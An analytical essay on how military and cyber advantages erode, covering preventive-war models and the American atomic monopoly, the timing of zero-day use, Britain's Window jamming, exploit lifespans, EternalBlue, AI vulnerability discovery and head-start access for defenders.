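Secrecy about a programme's progress can protect a rival, but Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that doubt about whether a programme exists can lead to an attack on a state that has none. If the leader can see a rival's decision to start a programme, the threat of war deters the rival and there is peace. If it can't, the rival may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. The leader knows this, and may attack on suspicion. The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq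 in 2003, which removed a government that had no active nuclear weapons programme.

Both models still assume the leader knows how much the capability will change the odds. In the later paper *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must instead estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but fewer than the earlier models predict. This result seems right for a new capability, since the leader may be unsure both how much its advantage is worth and when it will end.

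Bas and Coe also leave out limited attacks, such as a raid on a laboratory or the sabotage now proposed against rival AI projects. They reason that the motive for a limited attack would be the same as for a full war, though the attack would probably be less destructive and might have to be repeated.

Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in New Zealand as an example of a war driven by the expected spread of a weapon. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in the north got muskets from European traders and raided tribes further south that had none. By some estimates, nearly 30 years of war reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked because they expected the southern ones to get muskets soon. The timing fits this explanation, but they offer little direct evidence of what the raiders expected. Some of the raids avenged old defeats, and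 the prospect of easy victory could have tempted the northern tribes even if they had expected their lead to last.

In their model, war can also start before anyone has a lead. If both sides know which weapon is coming and one is likely to get it first, the other may attack at once. They apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, relying on the contested view that Israel feared an Egyptian strike on its nuclear reactor. Such wars should be rare, because states seldom know the effects of a weapon that neither side has.

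### What the atomic monopoly could do

The American atomic monopoly is a hard test for these models, because the United States had one of the most striking leads in history and did not attack. The bomb counts in the table come from figures the American government later declassified.

| Date | American atomic bombs | Relations with Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | A conference on the peace treaties has failed |
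| Mid-1946 | 9 | Soviet troops have just left Iran |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | Moscow keeps Eastern Europe out of the Marshall Plan |
| Mid-1948 | 50 | Moscow blockades West Berlin |
| Mid-1949 | About 170 | The blockade has ended; the first Soviet test follows in August |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. The early bombs were not kept assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Well into 1948, the air force had only about 30 aircraft able to carry them.

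In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, to judge what an atomic air offensive could achieve. As Holloway recounts, the committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Assuming that every bomb would go off where the planners intended, it expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But the Soviet army would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, and the bombing would probably rally the population behind its government. The committee still recommended using the bombs early if war came, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

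This was a judgement about the opening of a long war, and the attack would have used more bombs than the United States had when the committee began its work. A president who accepted that judgement could not treat the monopoly as an 80% chance of an easy victory. Bas and Coe's model keeps the leader's chance of winning constant until the rival catches up, but the American stockpile roughly quadrupled between mid-1947 and mid-1948 and more than tripled in the following year. A leader whose capability is improving that fast has a reason to wait, which the model leaves out.

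### When Washington expected a Soviet bomb

In July 1948 the head of the Central Intelligence Agency told President Harry Truman that there was a remote possibility the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most likely date. The agency repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one. Truman announced the test on 23 September, after scientists had analysed radioactive dust collected by an American aircraft over the Pacific.

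General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had been even further off when he suggested that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years. Two of the project's scientific leaders, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been more accurate in 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. According to Bas and Coe, the official estimates were wrong because analysts had so little information about the Soviet programme. Analysts didn't know how far Soviet spies had got into the American project, and some believed that the United States had cornered the uranium supply.

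In the model's terms, Washington thought λ would stay close to zero until about 1950 and then rise. Stalin's secrecy helped keep that estimate low, and the Soviet Union got its bomb about four years before the date Washington had thought most likely.

### The people who wanted to act

In 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would respond to any state outside its firm alliances that started to make atomic weapons by destroying that state's capacity to make them. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how American air force thinkers came to similar views. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." No defence could stop every bomber, so they thought it best to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off.

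In a private note of June 1946 that Bas and Coe quote, Truman wrote of getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The note is better evidence of his temper than of his policy, and he took no steps towards carrying it out.

Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made proposals closer to ultimatums than to preventive war, though *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study for the American defence department, lists both among those who saw a case for preventive war. In 1948 Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have its cities destroyed. Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy.

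Of these two demands, only international control addressed the commitment problem. A Soviet withdrawal from Germany would have been a concession for the present, but it would have left Soviet scientists free to go on building a bomb. International control would have removed the source of the coming change in power. The United States had proposed such control to the United Nations in June 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own and inspect dangerous atomic plants, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to give up its protection and trust a promise, and the talks failed.

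### What the monopoly won from Moscow

According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected large political gains from the bomb but did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react. Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as an act against the Soviet Union that upset the balance of power. At the London conference of September 1945, US Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but they conceded nothing important and the conference broke up.

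Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946. Truman later claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, and the United States had taken up Iran's complaint at the United Nations. During the Berlin blockade in July 1948, the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. It let people assume the planes carried atomic bombs, though none had the modifications needed to do so. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, but he kept up the blockade for another ten months.

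The bargaining models predict that a rival that fears a preventive attack will be willing to give up almost everything until it has caught up. The Soviet Union instead tightened its control of Eastern Europe throughout the American nuclear monopoly. The simplest explanation is that Stalin did not believe an attack was coming. He may have judged the American position correctly, since he knew how quickly the American army had gone home.

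Bas and Coe think the bomb had more influence than this. They point out that the Soviet Union avoided provoking the United States to the point of war before 1949, then approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Soviet behaviour did change, but the bomb is only one possible cause. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people by 1945 and needed time to recover, and the communist victory in China in 1949 made a war in Korea look more promising.

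### Why the United States did not strike

Several historians whom Bas and Coe discuss, including Marc Trachtenberg, argue that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union mainly because of the losses a war would bring. The United States had few bombs and few aircraft to deliver them, and it didn't know where the Soviet atomic plants were. It had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years, while the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe. The Harmon report supports this explanation, because it shows that military planners doubted an atomic attack would be enough to win.

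George Quester, an American political scientist, objected that this only raises the question of why the United States chose not to prepare for war when it could have. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it greatly strengthened its forces in about two years. Bas and Coe argue that it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948. They are probably right about the army, but the case is weaker for bombs. Much of the early growth in the stockpile came from new designs that needed less plutonium per bomb, and the United States tested these only in the spring of 1948.

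Bas and Coe argue that Washington did not hurry to strike because it thought it had time. If a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953, there was little reason to fight a war, or even prepare for one, in 1947. This explains the lack of hurry better than the burden of war alone does. They add that they can't tell from their model whether the expected delay was necessary to prevent a strike, since the burden of war might have prevented one anyway.

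The years after the test help separate the two explanations. Bas and Coe treat American detection of the test as the moment when power shifted, because they hold that the Soviet Union had delayed it until there was material for more bombs. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* suggests that the Soviet Union had less material to spare. Stalin asked whether the plutonium for the first bomb could be split between two weaker ones, so that one would be left over, and his chief designer told him that it could not. The United States therefore still led in usable weapons after the test, but it could no longer believe that a Soviet bomb was years away. If that belief had been its only reason for holding back, late 1949 and 1950 were the time to strike, but it rearmed instead.

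Debs and Monteiro find that a credible threat of preventive war should deter a state from pursuing a bomb if its programme is visible. That result applies here, rather than their argument about hidden programmes, because Washington knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. Stalin went ahead, which suggests that he did not find the threat credible. This again favours cost or restraint over the expected delay as the reason the United States did not strike.

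The defence department study gives most weight to "the strong moral aversion in the United States to initiating war". It also cites George Kennan's argument, as a diplomat, that Stalin was far less of a gambler than Hitler, so the United States could contain him without a war. In September 1950 Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Moral restraint is hard to measure, though, because leaders can easily condemn a war that their generals don't expect to win. The same government had burned Japanese cities and was planning to destroy Soviet ones if war came. Its moral objection was to starting a war, and that objection could still have been decisive.

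Up to 1948, the small number of bombs and the danger to Western Europe are enough to explain why the United States did not strike. The expected date of the Soviet bomb helps explain why so few people in power tried to build more bombs or reduce that danger.

### The years just after

In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling a weapon in by ship. By this measure, the United States was in a better position to attack than at any time during its nuclear monopoly.

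NSC-68, a US government paper of April 1950 written by a group led by the State Department official Paul Nitze, considered a first strike on the Soviet Union. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954 and be able to do serious damage to the United States. NSC-68 still rejected a first strike, on the grounds that atomic attacks alone would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman did not adopt the paper as policy until after the Korean War began. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, this meant tripling the defence budget for the following year.

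Public calls for a strike grew louder. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and Truman's government disowned the remark. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

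Trachtenberg studied this period in *A “Wasting Asset”* (1988), whose title refers to an advantage that loses value with time. He found that worry about losing the lead extended well beyond a few generals and influenced policy at the highest levels. Yet when China entered the Korean War at the end of 1950, American leaders avoided a wider war because they felt unready for one. They became more willing to threaten escalation in 1952 and 1953, after the rearmament had taken effect.

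By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union, on later estimates, had a little over 100. The American lead in usable force was therefore most valuable some years after the monopoly had ended. That September President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his government's formal policy ruled out preventive war. By then both countries had tested hydrogen bombs, and a war could easily have destroyed more than half of the prize. Under Powell's condition, no fall in the leader's chances makes an attack worthwhile once war would destroy half of the prize.

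## How using a capability shortens the lead

Many capabilities work only while the other side is unprepared. Using one gives the leader an immediate gain, but it also shows the rival what to defend against and may give it something to copy. A secret way into a rival's computers fails once the rival fixes the flaw, and a method of jamming radar fails once the rival changes its radar. The atomic bomb, by contrast, worked as well after Hiroshima as before, because knowing about it gave nobody a way to stop it.

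Waiting has risks too, since the rival may fix the flaw by chance or discover the same method. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) offers a model for choosing when to use the capability.

### A threshold for use

In their model, someone holds a single means of breaking into a target's computers. Each year the holder knows the stakes, which are how much it could gain by using the capability now, but it knows only the odds of different stakes in later years. Stealth, S, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the holder uses it now, and persistence, P, is the chance if the holder doesn't. The model multiplies next year's gain by a discount w, such as 0.9, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now.

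Let V be the value of having a working capability at the start of a year, before the stakes are known. If the stakes turn out to be s, using the capability is worth

s + wSV

because the holder gets s now and has a chance S of still having a working capability next year. Waiting is worth wPV. Using it is therefore better when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the capability, which is the extra risk of losing it multiplied by the discounted value of what the holder would lose.

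V depends in turn on how often the holder acts. Suppose it acts whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If q is the chance of that in a given year, and G is the average of the stakes when it happens, then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

which gives

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

The best threshold maximizes V. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a fair die. Take w = 0.9, S = 0.4 and P = 0.8. With a threshold of 3, q is two-thirds and G is 4.5, so V is 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. Using the capability now reduces its expected future value by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77, or 2.08, so the holder should act only on stakes of 3 or more.

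If persistence is 0.95 instead, V rises to 6.37 and the loss from using the capability rises to 3.15, so the holder waits until the stakes are at least 4. The table also shows two lower values of persistence, with stealth kept at 0.4.

| Persistence | Average life if unused | Cost of use | Act on stakes of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 years | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 1.51 | 2 or more |
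| 0.8 | 5 years | 2.08 | 3 or more |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 3.15 | 4 or more |

The holder of a capability should use it sooner if it is likely to become useless soon anyway. Higher stealth also favours early use. If persistence stays at 0.8 and stealth rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the holder should use the capability however low the stakes, because it loses little by doing so.

The best time to act also depends on how much the stakes vary. A thief who sells stolen credit card numbers gains about as much in one year as in another, so he should use a flaw immediately and for as long as he can. For a state, a rare crisis may matter far more than anything in an ordinary year. If the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a holder with S = 0.4 and P = 0.8 waits for stakes of at least 8, so it acts on three of the six outcomes instead of four. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their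 safety by what they see in quiet years, since an attacker may be saving its best methods.

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant, is one of four cases to which the model is applied. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. It also escaped detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. All three factors favoured early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

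Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's decision to stop exporting rare earths in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Electronics makers need these materials, and China supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within days, but it and other countries then invested in new sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China gave up a lasting means of coercion for a small gain. They seem to have underestimated how much of China's leverage would survive. China still dominated rare-earth processing in 2025, when its export restrictions left carmakers in several countries short of magnets.

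This shows a general weakness of the case studies. Outsiders don't know how the government that made the decision judged stealth (S), persistence (P) and the stakes, and with hindsight they can choose values that make almost any decision look wise or foolish. The model is more useful for working out which way a change in persistence or stealth should move the decision.

### Window and the fear of a copy

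The basic rule counts what the holder loses by acting, but the rival may also gain. If using the capability gives the rival a copy that will do harm worth c, the holder should act only when

s > c + w(P − S)V

In the example where P is 0.8, setting c to 2 lowers V to 3.26 and raises the cost of use to 3.17, so the holder waits for a 4 instead of a 3.

During the Second World War, Britain delayed using a simple way to jam radar for fear that Germany would copy it. By early 1942 British scientists had found that strips of metal foil, cut to about half the wavelength of a German radar and dropped in bundles, filled the radar's screen with false echoes. They called the method Window. British commanders came close to using it that spring, but trials showed that it would also blind the radars of Britain's own night fighters. Because the Germans could learn how to make it from the first strips that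 fell on Germany, the defenders of British cities wanted better radar before it was used.

R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence who pressed for the use of Window, describes the debate in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). By the summer of 1943 the case for waiting had weakened. Most German bombers were in Russia or the Mediterranean, so a German copy would do Britain less harm than in 1942, and newer British radars were on the way. Britain's own bomber force had grown and was losing nearly one aircraft in twenty on each raid. In the formula, c had fallen and s had risen. Churchill approved Window, and British bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943.

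The losses in the table come from *The Bomber Command War Diaries* (Middlebrook and Everitt, 1985).

| Target and date (1943) | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March–July | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| Berlin, 23 August | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |

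The Hamburg raids killed more than 30,000 people. Britain lost 87 aircraft, when it would have lost about 146 at the Ruhr loss rate. But the benefit shrank with each raid, and by the end of August losses were higher than before Window. Some of the rise had other causes. A violent storm hit the last Hamburg raid, and bombers flying to Berlin spent longer over Germany. Still, Britain had lost only 4.6% of the aircraft it sent on three raids on Berlin in March 1943, before Window.

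Germany first adapted by changing its tactics. Before Window, a ground controller had used radar to guide each fighter towards a single bomber. Afterwards, single-seat fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights, a method the Luftwaffe had begun to try three weeks before the Hamburg raids. Controllers also broadcast a running commentary on where the mass of bombers was heading, which they could still judge from the cloud of false echoes. New equipment took longer. A night-fighter radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing Window strips did not disturb, came into wide use around the start of 1944. In July 1944 a German crew landed a fighter carrying this radar in England by mistake, and the British soon had strips that worked against it.

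Window gave the bombers a large advantage over the night fighters for about a month, though it kept hampering radar-guided guns for much longer. Britain had feared that Germany would copy it, and in October 1943 German bombers dropped foil over England. Germany used foil again in a bombing campaign early in 1944, but had too few bombers to gain much from it.

Secrecy had also given the British less protection than they thought. German engineers had tested the same idea in 1942, and Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, had restricted the work because he feared Britain would learn of it. Britain's first use removed Germany's reason for holding back, although it didn't give Germany a new idea.

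It's hard to say whether Britain waited too long. In 1942 its raids were mostly smaller and Germany was bombing English cities, so starting then would have saved fewer aircraft and risked more. The delay is harder to defend by the spring of 1943, though it caused fewer losses than the 872 aircraft lost over the Ruhr might suggest. If the advantage over the fighters lasted about a month whenever it began, starting in March would mostly have brought the same saving earlier. The main benefit would have been several more months of interference with the guns.

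### How long a secret flaw lasts

Researchers have tried to measure the persistence of zero-days directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016, using data from a company they call Busby. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited this RAND study on how rarely two searchers find the same flaw.

Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the discovery of the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. CyberScoop reports the share as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Busby took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, so the holder had a long time to use what it had built.

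If the yearly risk of failure is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5% of exploits stop working each year, a persistence of 0.865. This exceeds the 5.7% lost to rediscovery, probably partly because exploits can stop working without anyone else finding the flaw. For example, software upgrades made some of them obsolete (The Intercept, 2017).

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown, who disagreed with these figures. His company, Exodus, had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer. In his experience, the average life was closer to one year and the maximum was three. The difference affects when the holder should attack. Suppose that use halves the chance of survival and the stakes are again a roll of the die. If the average life is 6.9 years, the holder should wait for at least a 3. If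 it is one year, persistence is only 0.37, so the holder should act whatever the stakes.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more rediscovery. Of 2,679 serious flaws in four pieces of software, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library with poor records. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures are corrected, because an earlier version of the paper had counted some automatic duplicates in Chrome's records as separate discoveries.

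The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws reported to the developer, often for a reward, and checked whether somebody else reported the same flaw before the fix came out. Easily found flaws will turn up often in such records. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND study, compared a private collection of flaws, built for use in attacks, with what later became public. Attackers have reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, so one would expect a lower rate of rediscovery. The RAND sample is also much smaller, with full dates for only about 127 flaws.

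Both counts may be too low for a government that wants to know whether its rivals share its secrets. People rarely report a flaw after a fix is out, and criminals and spies don't report flaws at all. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly notes that the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, not how often another intelligence agency finds them in secret. As a small check, Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in a leaked set of American hacking tools, though they warn against reading much into so few cases.

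The difference between about 6% and 22% still matters in practice. Android had 287 serious recorded flaws in 2016. At 6%, a second party would have found about 17 of them, and at 21.9%, about 63. An American government committee weighs the risk that someone else will find a flaw when it decides whether to tell the developer or keep the flaw for spying. Keeping it preserves a means of attack but leaves the government's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

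### EternalBlue

The best-known tool from that leak is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly used. The *Washington Post*, citing former officials, reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
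| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye, a group linked to China, uses related NSA tools |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts to publish NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a fix for the flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and both governments blamed Russia's military. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), each attack caused billions of dollars in damage.

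Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. It was released before the new attackers could use the capability, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so a single computer without the fix could endanger others that had it.

The NSA had apparently used EternalBlue stealthily enough to keep the flaw secret for years, and the leak made it available to everyone. But *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, shows that a group of the same name had some of the agency's tools before the leak. On 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, a program that stays only in a computer's memory and lets an intruder load other malicious software. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, dates DoublePulsar's publication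 to 14 April 2017, more than a year later.

Buckeye delivered DoublePulsar with its own exploit, and Symantec did not find that the group had EternalBlue. The exploit relied on two flaws. Two other leaked NSA tools used one of them, and Buckeye apparently discovered the other itself. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one, and the group never used the NSA's program for managing the tools, which suggests that it had obtained only a few of them.

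Nobody has established how Buckeye got them. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Symantec considers a break-in at an NSA server or a leak by an insider possible but less well supported. If the traffic explanation is right, the NSA gave a rival the tools by using them, and then kept using them without knowing it had lost its lead. In Axelrod and Iliev's model that year would count as a success, because stealth measures only whether the capability still works. An estimate of c would have to include the lost lead.

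Buckeye's own flaw also stayed usable for at least three years. The group was using it by March 2016, Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019. Somebody was still developing the exploit 11 days after the fix. By then Buckeye had apparently been inactive for nearly two years, so it may have passed the exploit to another group.

Keeping the flaw probably looked like a good decision to the NSA for most of those years. The agency's gains are secret, so a full accounting is impossible, but most of the harm fell on hospitals, shipping companies and others who had no part in the decision. An agency that counts only its own gains and losses will set c too low and keep such flaws for too long.

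### Replacing what wears out

The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons' ability to do harm is more temporary than that of other weapons. How long a cyberweapon lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, the kind of access, the damage it is built to do, and who is attacking and defending. For example, an old exploit stays useful against a defender who is slow to install updates. RAND found that phones receive minor software updates every 20 days on average, compared with 178 days for industrial control systems.

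Smeets concludes that the short life of cyber weapons favours great powers, which can afford to keep buying replacements. It also changes the reasons to cooperate, since an ally that uses a shared exploit can expose it for everyone. A separate RAND study estimates that keeping at least five working cyber weapons would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each.

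The shorter an exploit's life, the more replacements a state needs. A state with five exploits must replace about seven in a decade if they last 6.9 years on average, and 50 if they last one year. A steady supply also lowers the threshold for use. In the example with P = 0.8, a working capability is worth 5.77 to its holder. If the holder can quickly buy another for 2, it loses at most 2 when one stops working. The expected loss from use then falls from 2.08 to 0.72, and the holder should use the capability whatever the stakes.

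Losing one exploit doesn't necessarily end a lead in hacking. The lead ends when the rival can find and build exploits as quickly as the leader can, or when defenders close flaws faster than the leader can replace the lost exploits.

### Whether AI search has shortened these lives

AI tools that search for flaws could change the figures for persistence, because they may find flaws that others have stockpiled. Google said in July 2025 that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had discovered one in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, before they could use it. Google's analysts already had signs that an attack was coming, so the agent had some guidance in its search.

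AI has also found flaws that people had missed for decades. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In the final of an American government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, fixed 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well.

These results show that AI can expose long-lived flaws, but not that the average life has fallen. Companies announce their most striking finds, and a flaw may have existed for longer than anyone has secretly held an exploit for it. A direct test would need dated records from a private stockpile like Busby's, covering the periods before and after 2025, but the owners of such stockpiles seldom let researchers see them. The 2026 tests by AISI and CAISI don't settle the question either, because they measured how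 well models carry out attacks, not how often models find the flaws that states are hiding.

There is reason to expect a large effect, because if many defenders search the same code with similar tools, only those of a holder's flaws that the tools miss will survive. But late fixes and new code help the attacker, as in the 100-flaw example, and the attacker can use AI to replace lost exploits. The average life of an exploit could therefore fall sharply while the number available to a skilled attacker stays the same.

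If the average life of an attacker's stockpiled exploits falls from 6.9 years to two, and use still halves their chance of survival, then in the model the attacker should act on stakes of 2 or more instead of waiting for a 3. Axelrod and Iliev predicted the same effect from the growing market for zero-days, since more searching lowers persistence and leads attackers to use exploits sooner. The pressure to use them early would be strongest just before defenders get a much better search tool, because an attacker who expects to lose most of its stockpile within months has little reason to save it.

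Detected attacks showed no such rush by the end of 2025. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it ends before the more capable hacking models of 2026.

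## Using a lead to prepare defences

Whoever is first to find a new kind of attack can use the lead to prepare defences against it. Britain did some of this with Window, by holding back the foil strips while it improved its own radars. A company with an AI model that is good at hacking can do the same, and can also let other defenders use the model before attackers have a similar one.

### The adaptation buffer

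In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

Toner thinks the period is bound to end because falling costs put any fixed level of AI performance, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, within more people's reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and inspection, and were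 enforceable partly because bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

The buffer can be longer than the lead time because it starts when somebody can clearly forecast the capability. If tests give four months' warning of a capability, and its first holder then stays eight months ahead of attackers, defenders have 12 months to prepare. Slowing the capability's spread or improving forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer. Improving forecasts has the advantage of not restricting anyone's access.

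Many of the preparations on Toner's list don't involve AI. They include training the operators of power and water systems, planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack and, against biological attacks, screening orders for DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already given such measures a common aim of reducing the expected harm once a capability has spread to a given extent. By that standard, a long buffer is useless if attackers can do as much damage at the end as they could have at the start.

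Toner doesn't claim that the strategy will always work. Several threats might arrive at once, or defences might take too long to build. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Will the defence be ready in time?

One way to use a lead is to give defenders access to the capability first. Commey's formula for the length of a lead adds up the routes by which a rival could gain the capability. Commey also calculates the probability that giving defenders a head start protects anyone.

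Suppose that selected defenders receive a model today and the public will receive it after τ years. A defender is safe only after it has finished deploying whatever protection the model helps it build, which takes 1/μ years on average. Meanwhile, an adversary looks for a substitute, which takes 1/λ years on average. The head start succeeds if the defence is in place before the adversary finds its substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is

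[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average, and λ, the adversary's rate, is 0.95 a year. With a six-month window, the two parts are 72% and 82%, and the chance of success is about 60%. If the adversary also needs only five months on average, λ is 2.4. The two parts become 51% and 91%, and the chance of success falls to about 47%.

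| | Adversary needs about 13 months | Adversary needs 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month window | 60% | 47% |
| One-year window | 70% | 51% |
| Window that never closes | 72% | 51% |
| Six-month window, deployment twice as fast | 80% | 66% |

Against the faster adversary, waiting another six months adds only four percentage points to the chance of success, while doubling the speed of deployment adds 19. Commey gives a harsher example in which deployment takes two years on average and the adversary needs three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it can't raise the chance above one in nine.

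These figures are for one typical deployment. If a thousand unconnected organisations each protect themselves, 60% of them can be expected to be safe in time. That figure is too high for a network that an attacker can enter through any of ten systems. Even if no adversary could ever find a substitute, each system would have only a 71% chance of being ready within six months. If the ten are independent, the chance that all are ready is about 3%.

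The formula also assumes that the defences work and that no recipient leaks the model.

### Whom a restriction delays

While selected defenders use their head start, everyone else has to wait or find another way to get the capability. A state's hackers may have several, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer probably has none. Commey shows that if adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restricting access gives the adversaries more time with the capability than those defenders get.

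At Commey's baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 39% chance of still having no substitute for the model after one year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model on the first day would therefore have made more difference to the defender. If the adversary's rate of finding a substitute is 2.4 a year, its chance of still having none after one year is only 9%, so the restriction has mostly delayed defenders.

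This result alone isn't a reason to publish. Commey gives an example in which the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender, but the model is five times as useful to the adversary. With substitution rates of 2 for the adversary and 0.5 for the defender, publication adds an expected 0.68 to the adversary's capability over a year and 0.61 to the defender's. Petty criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a capability, would gain nearly its full value from publication.

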